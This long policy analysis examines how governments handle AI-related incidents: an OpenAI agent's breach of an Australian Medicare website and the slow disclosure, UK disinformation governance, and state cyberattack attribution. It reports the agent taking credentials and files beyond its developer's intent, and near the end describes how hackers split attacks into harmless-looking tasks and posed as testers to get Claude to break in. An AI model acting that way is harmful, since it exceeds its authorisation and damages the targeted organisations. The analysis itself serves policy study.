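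An email arrived at 2:42 on a Thursday morning in an inbox that Services Australia keeps for cyber security tips from the public. The sender reported that an OpenAI model had found and used a "security vulnerability", and offered supporting evidence and a briefing. Staff found the email during a daily check of the inbox at 2:12 on Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours later.

The cyber security team started to check the claim on Monday, after the weekend, and its head, Garrett McDonald, gave other technology executives at the agency "an initial heads-up" about a potential vulnerability. Analysts worked through the night, and on Tuesday the team confirmed the vulnerability. Services Australia informed the Australian Cyber Security Centre the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The centre is part of the Australian Signals Directorate,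 the country's signals intelligence agency.

The central bodies did not hear about the incident for another four days. They included the National Cyber Security Coordinator, who brings agencies together after a major cyber incident, and the Australian AI Safety Institute, which had the most obvious interest in a model that had done something its developer never intended.

The email was worded as a vulnerability report, which probably contributed to this. The cyber security team competently set about working out whether the weakness was real and how to fix it. Such a report doesn't prompt a duty officer to ask whether the Prime Minister should know that a foreign company's AI system has broken into a federal website. But the email did include that fact, so the government had the essential information on the first day.

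The first notice was also incomplete. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but Stanciuc later reported that the agent had taken login credentials and internal files. If that is right, a recipient who relied on the email alone would have underestimated the seriousness of the breach.

OpenAI contacted the other agencies separately, telling Victoria's health department on 10 September, the New South Wales bureau on 18 September and the Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September. The institute was the last of the four agencies to be told, although the agent had targeted it first, on 19 June, before turning to Medicare. Smalley and Greig reported OpenAI's view that this case did not meet its criterion for disclosure because the activity "seemed consistent with public access". At that point, OpenAI alone decided which attempts to disclose to the Australian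 authorities.

### What the rapid review found

Albanese said publicly that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach, as ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reported on 24 September. His department, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), began a review the same day. Under its *Terms of Reference*, PM&C was to examine whether existing laws, roles and information-sharing arrangements were good enough for a cyber incident involving AI. PM&C worked with the Coordinator, the Signals Directorate, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia, so several of the reviewers were examining their own agencies' conduct.

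PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* judged the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate, but described the company's cooperation since then as constructive. It also identified three connected problems within government.

The first concerned the purpose of the existing procedures. PM&C considered them well suited to malicious cyber activity, but found that they were "not designed to identify and respond to novel incidents of this kind". After a hostile intrusion, officials try to remove the intruder and work out who it was. Here, OpenAI had written in to identify itself, and as far as it could tell, the agent had no continuing access. It was more important to know whether OpenAI's models had entered other systems and whether they might do so again.

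Only OpenAI could answer that. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reported that by early October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents and was spending more than US$500,000 a day to search its records for others. An agency that repaired its own server and closed the case would not have learned about the incidents elsewhere.

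Officials were also unsure whether the incident was new and, if so, how new. According to PM&C, this uncertainty kept the government from considering the wider policy, regulatory and strategic implications early on. Their hesitation is understandable, because the breach itself was ordinary but no person had decided to commit it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee that it was "not super-sophisticated". OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) called it "a new kind of cyber incident", but only on 28 September, well after officials had to decide.

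Finally, PM&C concluded that information needed to move faster between the technical agencies, the agencies that support them and the Coordinator. The cyber security centre knew about the incident on 15 September, but the Coordinator, whose job is to connect such a centre with everyone else, did not learn of it until about 19 September.

OpenAI and Services Australia both chose to check before reporting. OpenAI waited until it understood the facts, and Services Australia told other technology executives about a possible weakness but confirmed it before telling anyone outside the agency. Checking first avoids false alarms. If a security team forwarded every tip from the public to the Prime Minister's office, the office would soon stop reading them. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had since decided it was better to share partial information early and make sure several parts of government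 received it.

### What the government accepted

On 10 November 2026 the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted them all. However, many of them only ask officials to consider a measure, so accepting them does not commit the government to adopting it.

The clearest example is Recommendation 3, which is for the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The reporting would cover misaligned behaviour (an AI system acting in ways its developers or users did not intend) and cyber incidents that AI agents cause. EconoTimes pointed out that the recommendation creates no new duty and sets no start date. At the October hearing, OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic said they would welcome mandatory reporting.

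According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), Recommendation 4 is for the government to explore options that might make companies willing to report, such as legal protection for developers who disclose incidents and near misses. The protection would be modelled on an existing Australian rule that limits how agencies may use what a victim tells them about a cyber attack. Including near misses would cover cases like the one at the Institute of Health and Welfare, where an agent tried to reach private data and failed. But the protection could also keep information from regulators, as the British cyber agency's promise of confidentiality can.

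Recommendation 8 asks the Attorney-General's Department to consider changes to the criminal law, in consultation with the federal police, Home Affairs and others. One option is an offence for a company whose model behaves harmfully after the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". The offence could apply even if nobody intended the harm. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said that nobody should be able to argue they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reported that OpenAI would face no criminal penalties over the Medicare breach. Albanese did not answer directly when asked whether the June incident would have broken the proposed laws.

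Under one recommendation, agencies responsible for national crisis plans should examine how AI could affect the hazards in those plans, and report their findings and any proposed changes by the end of 2026. PM&C reasoned that AI will change how likely and how severe many kinds of emergency are, including ones unrelated to cyber security. This approach deals with AI within the existing categories, whereas The Strategist had called for a separate one. It would suit an AI-assisted biological attack, because health officials would have to treat the victims whatever tools the attackers used. It suits a runaway model less well, because no existing plan covers one.

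The remaining recommendations include AI training for agency staff, fewer government systems that anyone can reach from the internet, and staff exchanges with AI companies. The exchanges could give officials someone to call, which might matter more in an emergency than a reporting form.

Albanese went further than the review by announcing a new AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties. The government plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027. Bot Mutiny listed six duties the legislation might place on AI companies, including notifying the government rapidly of incidents, letting outsiders evaluate their models, and maintaining security controls throughout development. Until parliament passes such a law, an AI company in OpenAI's position has no new obligation to report to the Australian government.

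### How much would a faster handoff have changed?

The central bodies learned of the breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI's email came on day 83, so the government accounted for nine days of the delay, about a tenth. The table below shows how soon the central bodies would have learned of the breach if one or more steps had been faster.

| Scenario | Days from the breach until central bodies knew |
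|---|---|
| What happened | 92 |
| Services Australia passes the email on at once | 83 |
| OpenAI writes on 12 August, and the government still takes nine days | 63 |
| OpenAI writes on 12 August, and Services Australia passes the email on at once | 54 |
| OpenAI notices the breach and writes the same day, and the government still takes nine days | 9 |

Perfect coordination in Canberra would have shortened the delay by nine days. A strict reporting rule could have cut up to 29 more, but a deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI learned of this one. Better monitoring by OpenAI would have made the largest difference. The company says its current systems would have detected the activity and alerted staff for urgent review, and that it has since cut off live internet access in these research environments.

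Services Australia shares some responsibility for the 83 days, because it didn't notice the intruder on its own server either. At the hearing, Kwon agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email. The weakness was still there in September, so for almost three months a hostile intruder could have found it too, though no evidence has emerged that one did.

The nine-day delay in telling the Prime Minister's office left the government less time to ask OpenAI about other systems, warn other agencies and prepare a public statement. The tabled messages show staff worrying that the company might announce the breach before ministers were ready. The delay did less damage to security, because the agency began repairs while it was still checking the report, and telling the office sooner would not have closed the hole any faster.

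The breach also had a hazard category, despite the warning in February. The agent read non-public files, a loss of confidentiality, and wrote files to an internal server, which affects integrity. On paper, the cyber security minister would have led any crisis response, with Home Affairs coordinating. The published messages show no ministers disputing who should lead and no agencies trying to pass the case to each other. The Strategist was more accurate about who would be included, given how long the AI Safety Institute went without hearing about the breach.

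The agencies' gap was narrower than a missing category. Although somebody was responsible for the compromised server, nobody was clearly responsible for finding out why an American company's model had compromised it, and Australia had no AI safety regulator to ask. There was also no effective escalation threshold, a condition agreed in advance that would have moved the case to a higher level of government. A rule requiring any unauthorised entry by an AI agent to be reported to the Coordinator within 24 hours would have filled much of this gap without changing the list of hazards.

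Part of the delay may have had nothing to do with AI. In June 2024 the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) published an audit of how Services Australia managed cyber security incidents. GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024) reported that the auditors rated its arrangements "partly effective" and thought the agency was poorly placed to keep services running, or to restore them, after a major breach. Services Australia agreed to ten recommendations, according to ANAO. The audit was two years old when the email arrived and dealt largely with recovery, so it can't show why the tip went unread. But a tip about any kind of intruder that arrived early that Thursday would probably have waited until Friday afternoon and then been delayed further by the weekend.

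The last four days fit PM&C's explanation better. By 15 September the ordinary cyber procedure had worked, since the agency had confirmed the weakness and told the right technical centre. The news then went no further, probably because the rest of the government did not seem to need to know about a weakness that staff were already repairing, with no sign of stolen medical records.

The incident is weak evidence about how Australia would handle an emergency. If the agent had shut down Medicare payments, people would have noticed within hours and ministers would have heard soon afterwards. The nine days are better evidence about incidents that look minor at first, which are also the most likely to leave each agency waiting for another to act. A separate AI category would have helped only if the person checking the inbox on 11 September had recognised that a report about a security vulnerability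 was also about AI.

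## False information at home and abroad: seven departments in the United Kingdom

British governments have struggled for years to decide who should protect the country's politics from foreign interference. In July 2020 a report on Russia by Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee described the defence of democratic processes as something of a "hot potato", because no organisation saw itself as having the overall lead. The government replied that its policy on Russia had "a clear line of accountability" from a group of officials to the National Security Adviser and ministers. This arrangement helps once officials know they are dealing with Russia, but it helps less when a false story is spreading and nobody knows who started it.

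In March 2026 the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee found that seven departments had some responsibility for countering foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI), and that none had overall leadership. It complained of a system that seemed to put "discussion and bureaucracy over action".

### Seven departments and a taskforce

| Department | Responsibility in March 2026 |
|---|---|
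| Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office | Counters FIMI in other countries |
| Ministry of Defence | Adds capabilities against hybrid threats, including the Army's 77th Brigade |
| Home Office | Leads on hostile information activity aimed at British audiences |
| Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Online safety and information threats within Britain |
| Cabinet Office | National security and crises in general |
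| Department for Culture, Media and Sport | The media |
| Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government | Elections |

The intelligence agencies support all seven departments, and Ofcom works independently of them. The Home Office and the science department overlapped most clearly, since both dealt with false information aimed at people in Britain. The science department had its own monitoring unit, the National Security Online Information Team, which its minister described in the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Correspondence with the Minister for AI and Online Safety* (2026).

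The division between domestic and foreign responsibilities causes more trouble than the number of departments. More than 1,300 accounts on X posed as young Scots who wanted independence. After President Trump ordered the bombing of Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025, the accounts started praising Iran's Supreme Leader and then went back to Scottish politics. Many had stopped posting when Iran's internet went down. By the time the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee asked X about them, the accounts had received more than 224 million views.

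Until someone noticed the link with Iran, the accounts looked like an ordinary domestic campaign, which is no department's business. The Home Office led because the audience was British, but the Foreign Office holds much of the government's knowledge of Iranian networks. The committee was concerned that the government made too little use of its diplomats' overseas knowledge at home. Philip Rycroft, a former senior civil servant who reviewed foreign interference for the government, went further. *Burnham’s Opportunity to Rethink Information Resilience*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, includes his description of the foreign and domestic split as "almost completely irrelevant in dealing with this problem".

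The government's main response to fragmentation has been the Defending Democracy Taskforce. According to a House of Lords Library briefing (2026), it brings ministers together with police and intelligence officials to coordinate the protection of political parties, elected officials and electoral infrastructure. As of March 2026, the Security Minister, Dan Jarvis, chaired the taskforce and co-chaired the Joint Election Security and Preparedness Unit with the elections minister. The departments keep their own powers and budgets.

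In a letter summarised with the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Correspondence with the Minister for Security, Home Office* (2026), Jarvis told MPs that the taskforce met regularly. He withheld operational details on national security grounds, so outsiders can't easily judge how well the taskforce works. The committee criticised the scope of the taskforce and the election unit, which it thought were built to protect elections, while foreign campaigns also target community relations or support for Ukraine.

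Vijay Rangarajan, who heads the Electoral Commission, told the committee that the "groundwork for foreign interference is laid entirely between elections". He gave the example of a deepfake (a convincing recording made or altered with AI) in which a sitting MP appeared to announce that he had joined another party. The authorities did not treat it as a crime because it appeared outside an election period. British law also gives people no general right to control the use of their likeness, so the MP would have had to rely on older law, such as copyright or privacy. The government has said it will explore creating such a right.

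### The Online Safety Act changes departments

The Online Safety Act 2023 is the main British law on what platforms must do about harmful content. The culture department developed the bill. In February 2023 the UK government created the science department and, in *Making Government Deliver for the British People*, gave it the job of getting the bill through its remaining stages. Parliament passed the Act that October. The culture department kept responsibility for traditional media, so ministers in two departments were responsible for different parts of Ofcom's work.

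In July 2026 the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the science department. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* returned online safety and policy on false information to an enlarged culture department, now called the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. The AI Security Institute and AI strategy went to the Cabinet Office, and most of the science work went to the business department.

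RUSI welcomed the change because it left one fewer department in the field. It also saw a conflict of interest in the science department, which had been trying to attract investment from large technology companies while pressing them over access to data and weak enforcement of their rules. Attracting investment often took priority. The culture department has less reason to be lenient with the companies. RUSI blamed the earlier split for "manifest confusion over ministerial responsibility", but acknowledged doubts about how much influence the culture department has in government.

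Others thought the reorganisation would do more harm than good. One peer called it a "phenomenal waste of time", and another warned that a year is "an eternity in AI", according to City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’*. The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works, thought the science department's creation had been unusually well planned because it brought related policies together. Computer Weekly's *Digital downgrade* noted that the AI minister now reports to both the Cabinet Office and the business department.

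The reorganisation also divided two responsibilities that used to belong to one department. Different departments are now responsible for the institute that tests AI models and for the law on what appears on social media, although companies increasingly build chatbots into social networks.

Which department oversees the Act matters less than it might seem, because Ofcom enforces it either way, and Ofcom has been slow for reasons of its own. It postponed its register of the largest platforms, which face extra duties, by a year to July 2026, and the minister then responsible complained about the delay.

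The Act doesn't require platforms to deal with false information unless the content is illegal or harmful to children. Even for illegal content, a platform only has to run a suitable removal system, so it may leave some posts up and still comply. The largest platforms must follow their own terms of service, but the Act sets no minimum standard for those terms, and a platform can rewrite them during a crisis.

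Parliament told Ofcom to set up an advisory committee on disinformation and misinformation (falsehoods that people spread without meaning harm). Ofcom did not do so until April 2025. It then renamed the group the Online Information Advisory Committee and limited its advice to content that the Act regulates. Lawful falsehoods about elections or health are therefore outside the committee's terms of reference, and moving responsibility for the Act to another department does not change that.

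### Proving that a foreign power is involved

The Act connects to foreign interference through a separate law. Section 13 of the National Security Act 2023 created a foreign interference offence, and the Online Safety Act lists it as a priority offence, which platforms must assess and guard against. As the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee explained, the offence has three conditions:

1. The person intends an interference effect, such as changing how people take part in an election.
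2. The conduct is itself a crime, or involves coercion or misrepresentation.
3. The person acts for or on behalf of a foreign power, and knows this or ought reasonably to know it.

The committee also described the law as covering conduct intended to benefit a foreign power.

The false Scots are a difficult case. People in Iran who pretend to be Scottish are plainly misrepresenting themselves, and the sudden praise for Khamenei suggests a political purpose. But an account's location doesn't show whether the person behind it works for the Iranian state, for a contractor or for themselves. A platform has to decide this from its own records, without the intelligence a government might have.

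Hostile states make their involvement harder to trace by working through bots, marketing companies and local content creators. In an announcement from Paris in June 2026, VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, accused an Israeli company called BlackCore of running an operation before the Scottish parliamentary elections. The House of Lords Library noted that it was unclear who had commissioned the work. The activity had apparently come from abroad, but nobody could say whether a foreign power was behind it without knowing who the client was.

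The British government may sometimes know who is responsible but say nothing, because a public accusation could expose a source. Platforms and Ofcom then have no official finding to rely on.

Melanie Dawes, Ofcom's chief executive, told the committee that the three conditions also make it hard for Ofcom to hold platforms to account. Companies seem to apply the offence unevenly. TikTok's representative could describe an Iranian network that had targeted Britain, but those from Meta and X knew of no specific case under the offence. Jonathan Hall, who reviews terrorism and state threat legislation for the government, worried that platforms could be left to "mark their own homework".

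The committee called the offence "unworkable in practice" and asked for an urgent review. That judgement may be too strong, since TikTok had an example and a court may convict where a platform could not decide. The third condition, the involvement of a foreign power, is also necessary. People often misrepresent themselves in politics, and without this condition the offence could reach a British activist with several false accounts. A looser test would catch more citizens as well as more hostile operations.

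Another of the committee's proposals avoids that problem. The committee wants platforms to show where each account was created, where it is now based, and whether its owner uses a virtual private network, which can hide a user's location. A location feature that X introduced in November 2025 helped journalists expose the false Scots. Such information would let readers and officials spot a false Scot without a criminal investigation, though it would not prove who employs the account's owner. The committee also asked for an opt-out for people persecuted by foreign governments.

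### Southport and Belfast

In July 2024 an attacker murdered three young girls in Southport, in north-west England. Within hours false claims about the suspect were spreading online. Extremist groups used these claims to organise anti-Muslim protests, and over several days rioters attacked migrant communities and injured police officers.

RUSI's commentary *Why the UK Now Needs a National Disinformation Agency*, published the following year, used the riots as its main example of fragmentation. It argued that one department dealt with platforms, another with public messages, and intelligence or military bodies with hostile states, leaving "no single entity with the mandate, resources, or authority" to coordinate them as events unfolded.

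A coordinator could have helped, but several of the powers it would have needed did not exist. Ofcom could not yet enforce the Online Safety Act's rules on illegal content, which came into force in March 2025. Even then, the rules might not have covered posts repeating the false name, because the Act's false communications offence applies only if the sender knows the message is false and intends it to cause real harm. Most of the people who repeated the name probably believed it. Police could arrest rioters and people who incited violence, but could not make a website withdraw a mistaken story.

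The public also lacked facts about the suspect. *Riot Starter* (Stockwell, 2026) quotes a parliamentary inquiry's conclusion that this absence "created a vacuum where misinformation was able to grow". Police hold such facts, but the law limits what they may publish before trial. None of the seven departments could have lifted those limits on the night.

AI contributed to the riots, though how much is uncertain. The false name first appeared on a website called Channel3Now. The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI’s role in fake news* quotes researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, who said the site's owners had set it up through a company that advertises AI-written content as an easy way to earn money. They also found that AI had repackaged articles on the site to make them look more credible. Other people used AI to make songs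 that urged listeners to "hunt down" groups they associated with the attacker, and images of white men chasing caricatures of Muslims.

This evidence links AI to the false story and to some of the incitement. It doesn't show that the riots would have been smaller without AI, since a person could have invented the name, and ordinary users spread it. The motive for the story appears to have been advertising income, which affects who is responsible. RUSI attributed some of the amplification to foreign interference, but a site that invents news for money is not acting for a foreign power. The Turing researchers therefore wanted Ofcom to examine the advertising payments in its work on fraudulent advertising.

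Belfast is a harder case still, because RUSI's account of it does not mention AI. In the summer of 2026, someone posted footage of a stabbing in the city. False claims and calls to action followed, and RUSI named Elon Musk and the British far-right activist Tommy Robinson among those who amplified them. Violence then broke out, which led to arrests and temporarily forced some people from their homes.

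The footage was apparently genuine, so a system for detecting deepfakes would not have helped. The best-known amplifiers were private individuals posting under their own names, so the foreign interference offence was of little use. Musk also owns X, where his posts have an enormous audience. Some of the calls to action may have been illegal, and police could investigate those. No British agency had the power to stop the rest of the speech, and many people would not want any agency to have that power.

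### Thresholds for an AI-driven crisis

The Turing researchers published their full study, *Adding Fuel to the Fire*, in February 2026. They reviewed existing research, interviewed 25 experts from government, industry and universities, and simulated a security incident involving AI. Horton (2026), in *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*, reported that they had identified at least 15 major crises since July 2024 in which AI-related information threats played a role.

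The crises include the terrorist attack at Bondi Beach in Australia in December 2025. A pro-Kremlin network shared a deepfake that seemed to show a survivor faking his injuries, and people viewed it more than 10 million times. Stockwell's study divides such threats into three stages. AI can create false material, spread it through automated accounts, and repeat it when people ask a chatbot what is happening.

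Chatbots can cause harm without a hostile state or a dishonest user. Grok, the chatbot built into X, labelled the Bondi deepfake authentic. It also labelled a genuine Metropolitan Police video of a protest as fake, a claim that received two million views. After the shooting of the American activist Charlie Kirk, it named an innocent person as the confirmed killer. British law does not clearly forbid most of this content. The study recommended that chatbots warn users not to rely on their answers while an incident is unfolding.

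The researchers proposed that government adopt a crisis plan specifically for AI. Officials would watch agreed indicators and escalate an incident when these passed a severity threshold. A threshold of this kind, which Australia lacked in the Medicare case, would give the seven departments a common signal to start work. Formal arrangements for sharing data with AI companies would let both sides act sooner.

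It is hard to choose indicators that officials can measure in time. Stockwell reports that after a driver rammed a crowd at Liverpool Football Club's victory parade in 2025, inauthentic accounts produced 40% of the speculation that the suspect was an immigrant or asylum seeker. A figure like that would be a useful indicator, but someone would have to identify the fake accounts while the rumour was still spreading.

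A threshold that depends on whether AI was involved could also miss important cases. Evidence about how Channel3Now worked emerged after the site had published the false name, and there is no sign that AI mattered in Belfast. An indicator based on how fast a dangerous claim is spreading, or on calls for violence at a particular place, would have worked in both cases, whatever tools people had used. Officials could then look for AI use as part of their response.

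The researchers were looking for crises in which AI threats had appeared, so their count of 15 doesn't show how common these threats are across all crises or how much harm they added. Poland Insight's *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises* reported the study's view that AI has so far mostly confused voters and has not decided elections. Interviews and a simulation can reveal weak points in a plan but can't measure how often it would fail. The project had a grant from the government's AI Security Institute, according to Stockwell (2025) in *Meta Oversight Board*, a submission to the body that reviews Meta's content decisions. The grant is no reason to dismiss the project's criticism of the government.

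### From a proposed centre to an announced one

In March 2026 the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee recommended putting a single organisation in charge, a National Counter Disinformation Centre that would identify and combat foreign campaigns against Britain. The centre would deal openly with the public, have a statutory basis, and answer to Parliament. The committee modelled it on agencies in Sweden, Ukraine and France, and on Britain's own National Cyber Security Centre.

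Rycroft published his review two days before the committee's report. The government had asked for it in December 2025, after a court sentenced Nathan Gill, a former member of the European Parliament, for taking bribes linked to Russia. Most of his 17 recommendations concern political money, but two deal with who is in charge. Rycroft wanted a clear lead among both ministers and senior officials for combating online interference, and a permanent secretary (the top civil servant in a department) to coordinate the defence of democracy as a whole.

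In June the committee's chair, Emily Thornberry, told the Commons that Rycroft and her committee had both recommended a statutory centre, according to Westminster Brief. That seems to overstate Rycroft's position. The House of Lords Library's list of his recommendations does not include a centre, although he cited the French and Swedish agencies as examples of what other countries had built. Someone could reasonably support appointing a lead official but have doubts about a statutory body, because an official can direct existing teams within weeks, while a statutory body needs legislation, staff and a budget.

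The government told the committee on 8 June that it would consider the recommendation for a centre alongside Rycroft's conclusions, without accepting or rejecting it. In July it said in the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *The Rycroft Review* (2026) that it accepted all his recommendations, though for several this meant further work or consultation. The Cabinet Secretary, who heads the civil service, appointed the Home Office's permanent secretary as lead official, who sets the direction of the Defending Democracy Taskforce and is supposed to hold other departments to their commitments. The response did not name a new lead minister for online interference or announce a centre.

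The government's position changed on 22 September, when Burnham told the United Nations General Assembly that he had ordered work to begin on a National Centre for Information Defence "to detect, attribute and disrupt" hostile state disinformation. Martin (2026) reported in *Burnham announces plan for new UK center to fight disinformation* that the Cabinet Office was understood to be leading the early work, and that Burnham had given few details of the centre's final shape. The next day, Thornberry said in a Foreign Affairs Committee (2026) statement that she was "absolutely delighted" and that the committee had recommended "exactly this".

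The committee had also asked for a statute and parliamentary oversight, and two months later it was still unclear whether the centre would have either. On 19 November, Alliance4Europe's *Making the National Centre for Information Defence (NCID) work* (2026) described the centre's remit as undefined. *It's the Networks, Stupid* (Pryce, 2026) supported the new centre but urged the government to agree its precise role quickly. Chatham House's *In the UK's fight against foreign disinformation* (2026), published in December, called the centre vital and argued that Britain must also make better use of its existing resources.

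The delay matters because the government has now given leading roles to three departments. The Home Office's top official directs the taskforce, the culture department has the powers over online safety and false information, and the Cabinet Office is designing the centre. If the centre takes over staff and authority from the other departments, it could end much of the fragmentation that the committee described. If those departments keep their staff and authority, the centre will add another organisation to coordinate.

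### Who decides what counts as disinformation?

Critics quickly attacked the plan as a threat to free speech. *UK plan to create ‘disinformation’ center* (2026), from the conservative American outlet Human Events, reported comparisons with George Orwell's Ministry of Truth and highlighted Burnham's remark about Russia amplifying "far-right narratives". In *The UK Gets Serious About Countering Disinformation*, Jankowicz (2026) asked whether the centre could survive such a backlash. In 2022, she had briefly led a disinformation board at the US Department of Homeland Security, which shut the board down after similar attacks.

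The slogan is unfair to a body whose announced task is dealing with hostile states, but it has a serious argument behind it. Foreign campaigns often amplify opinions that real citizens already hold. A centre that looks for these campaigns has to watch lawful domestic debate, and when it announces that Russia is promoting a view, people who hold it may feel that the state has called them dupes. The risk grows if the remit expands. The House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee, in listing the limits of the foreign interference offence, mentioned that the law doesn't explicitly cover "right wing propaganda being pushed by biased social media algorithms". A government centre assigned to deal with such propaganda would be judging domestic politics.

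RUSI proposed limiting a national agency to state-sponsored operations, keeping legitimate debate outside its remit and giving it independent oversight. It suggested using the foreign interference offence as a precedent. These safeguards answer much of the objection about speech, but they bring back the problem of proof, because the agency would have to show that a foreign state is involved before it could act. Its analysts could at least investigate suspicious accounts before establishing that, with better access to intelligence than a platform has.

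The limit would also have kept the centre out of much of what happened in Southport and Belfast. The centre could have looked for foreign accounts among those spreading the rumours and told the public what it found. Ofcom and the advertising companies would still have had to deal with the website that published the false name for advertising money, and the police would still have held the facts about the suspect.

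## Attacks by foreign states: who names the attacker and who may respond

Before a government can openly punish a foreign state for an attack, it must decide that the state was responsible. Investigators gather technical evidence, intelligence analysts judge what it means, and political leaders decide whether to accuse anyone publicly. The leaders then choose a response, such as criminal charges, sanctions or a cyber operation. Different officials control each step, and those officials need different amounts of proof.

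### From technical evidence to a public accusation

The evidence usually comes first from a victim, or from a company whose product the attackers used. It may include malicious code, server addresses and the hours when the attackers were active. In the United States, CISA can study what victims choose to share, and the FBI can get more with a court order. The evidence is often enough to link several break-ins to one group, but it may not show who the group works for.

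Intelligence agencies try to identify the attacker by adding intercepted messages, informants' reports and their knowledge of earlier operations to the technical evidence, and then state how confident they are. In American practice, "high confidence" means that a judgement rests on good information from several sources, but it can still be wrong. It may also depend on secret material that no defence lawyer has challenged.

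Analysts also have to say how closely a state was involved. La Nación (2026) reported that in September 2026 the FBI, the NSA and CISA accused DeepSeek, Alibaba and two other Chinese AI developers of extracting capabilities from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". International law generally makes a state responsible for a private group's actions if the group follows the state's instructions or is under its direction or control. A government can know about an action without ordering it, so awareness alone is a better basis for a complaint than for retaliation.

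Publicly accusing a state is a political decision. In the United States the White House usually coordinates it, and in Britain ministers make it. No statute in either country sets a standard of proof, and leaders may stay silent to protect a source or a negotiation.

Political leaders may also claim too much. In July 2026 President Trump accused China of "the largest compromise of election data in history", which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) listed among several claims that were exaggerated or had no basis in fact. China called the accusation baseless but kept its reply restrained, apparently to protect improving relations. Unsupported accusations hurt intelligence agencies because foreign governments may be slower to believe the next one.

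Other countries also make accusations that outsiders can't check. In October 2025 a Chinese ministry accused the NSA of using 42 types of "special cyberattack weapons" against China's national time centre. The ministry said it had evidence but published none with the accusation, according to Fortune (2025). Governments may withhold proof to protect their sources, but a government that has no proof can give the same excuse.

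### Choosing a response

*Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025), a study from the American research organisation RAND, sets out questions to help officials choose among responses to AI-enabled cyberattacks. The options cover diplomacy, law enforcement, finance, commerce, the military, intelligence and work with private companies. The table shows who controls some of the main options in the United States.

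| Response | Who decides | Proof needed | Possible harm to other agencies' work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal charges | Justice Department | Probable cause to charge; proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict | Evidence in court may expose a source |
| Sanctions | Treasury, with the State Department | A reasonable factual basis, which may include classified material | May disrupt negotiations |
| Diplomatic protest | State Department | No fixed standard, but allies may want evidence | May tell the attackers what investigators know |
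| Closing accounts | The platform or AI company | A breach of the company's rules | Ends a chance to watch the attackers |
| Military cyber operation | President, or a commander with delegated authority | An intelligence assessment and a legal basis | May destroy access that spies are using |

Governments often combine these responses. In March 2025 China's foreign ministry objected to both American hacking charges against 12 Chinese nationals and the use of sanctions, according to Beijing Review's *China rejects U.S. groundless accusations on cyberattack* (2025). Defendants who stay in China are unlikely to face an American court, so prosecutors may never have to prove such charges beyond reasonable doubt. The charges still put evidence on the public record and make travel risky for the defendants.

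Police can also disrupt an operation before anyone settles which state is behind it. In August 2026 the Justice Department and the FBI, with a court's authorisation, seized internet domains used by two hacking platforms. They said that a state-sponsored Chinese group called QTFY ran the platforms. A Chinese spokesman replied that the statement "lacks evidence", according to *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. A judge who authorises a seizure needs reason to believe that criminals are using the domain, but doesn't have to decide whether a foreign government employs them.

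A seizure alerts the hackers that they have been found, so intelligence officers may prefer to keep watching. In 2010, the Washington Post reported on an unusually direct clash of this kind, in which both sides had reasonable positions and somebody had to choose between them. American military specialists had dismantled an online forum in 2008 that the CIA and the Saudi government had set up to uncover terrorist plots. Commanders believed that extremists were using the forum to plan attacks on American troops in Iraq, while the CIA objected to losing a source of intelligence.

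Agencies can also disagree about timing. The three agencies published their warning about Chinese AI developers shortly before planned talks between Trump and President Xi Jinping. Companies losing their technology needed the warning promptly, but diplomats preparing for the talks might have preferred to wait. China's foreign ministry responded by telling the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears".

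### The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that hackers were using its Claude models to break into other organisations. An automated system had flagged the activity, and staff then investigated. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous capabilities, described the case to Congress that December. According to the hearing record, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack.

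The hackers aimed at about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. They got into only a handful. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) explains how the attacks worked:

1. A person chose a target and entered it into a system built around Claude Code, an AI agent for programming.
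2. The system split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless separately. The hackers also told Claude that they worked for a cybersecurity company and were testing defences.
3. Claude scanned the target's network, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. A person reviewed the findings before the break-in began.
4. Once inside, Claude collected passwords, tested where they worked, and sorted stolen data by its value to intelligence services. A person approved what to take.

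Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the hands-on work. In its example of a break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. Human operators made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign, according to Anthropic's summary. Graham compared this to a team of ten people working under one manager.

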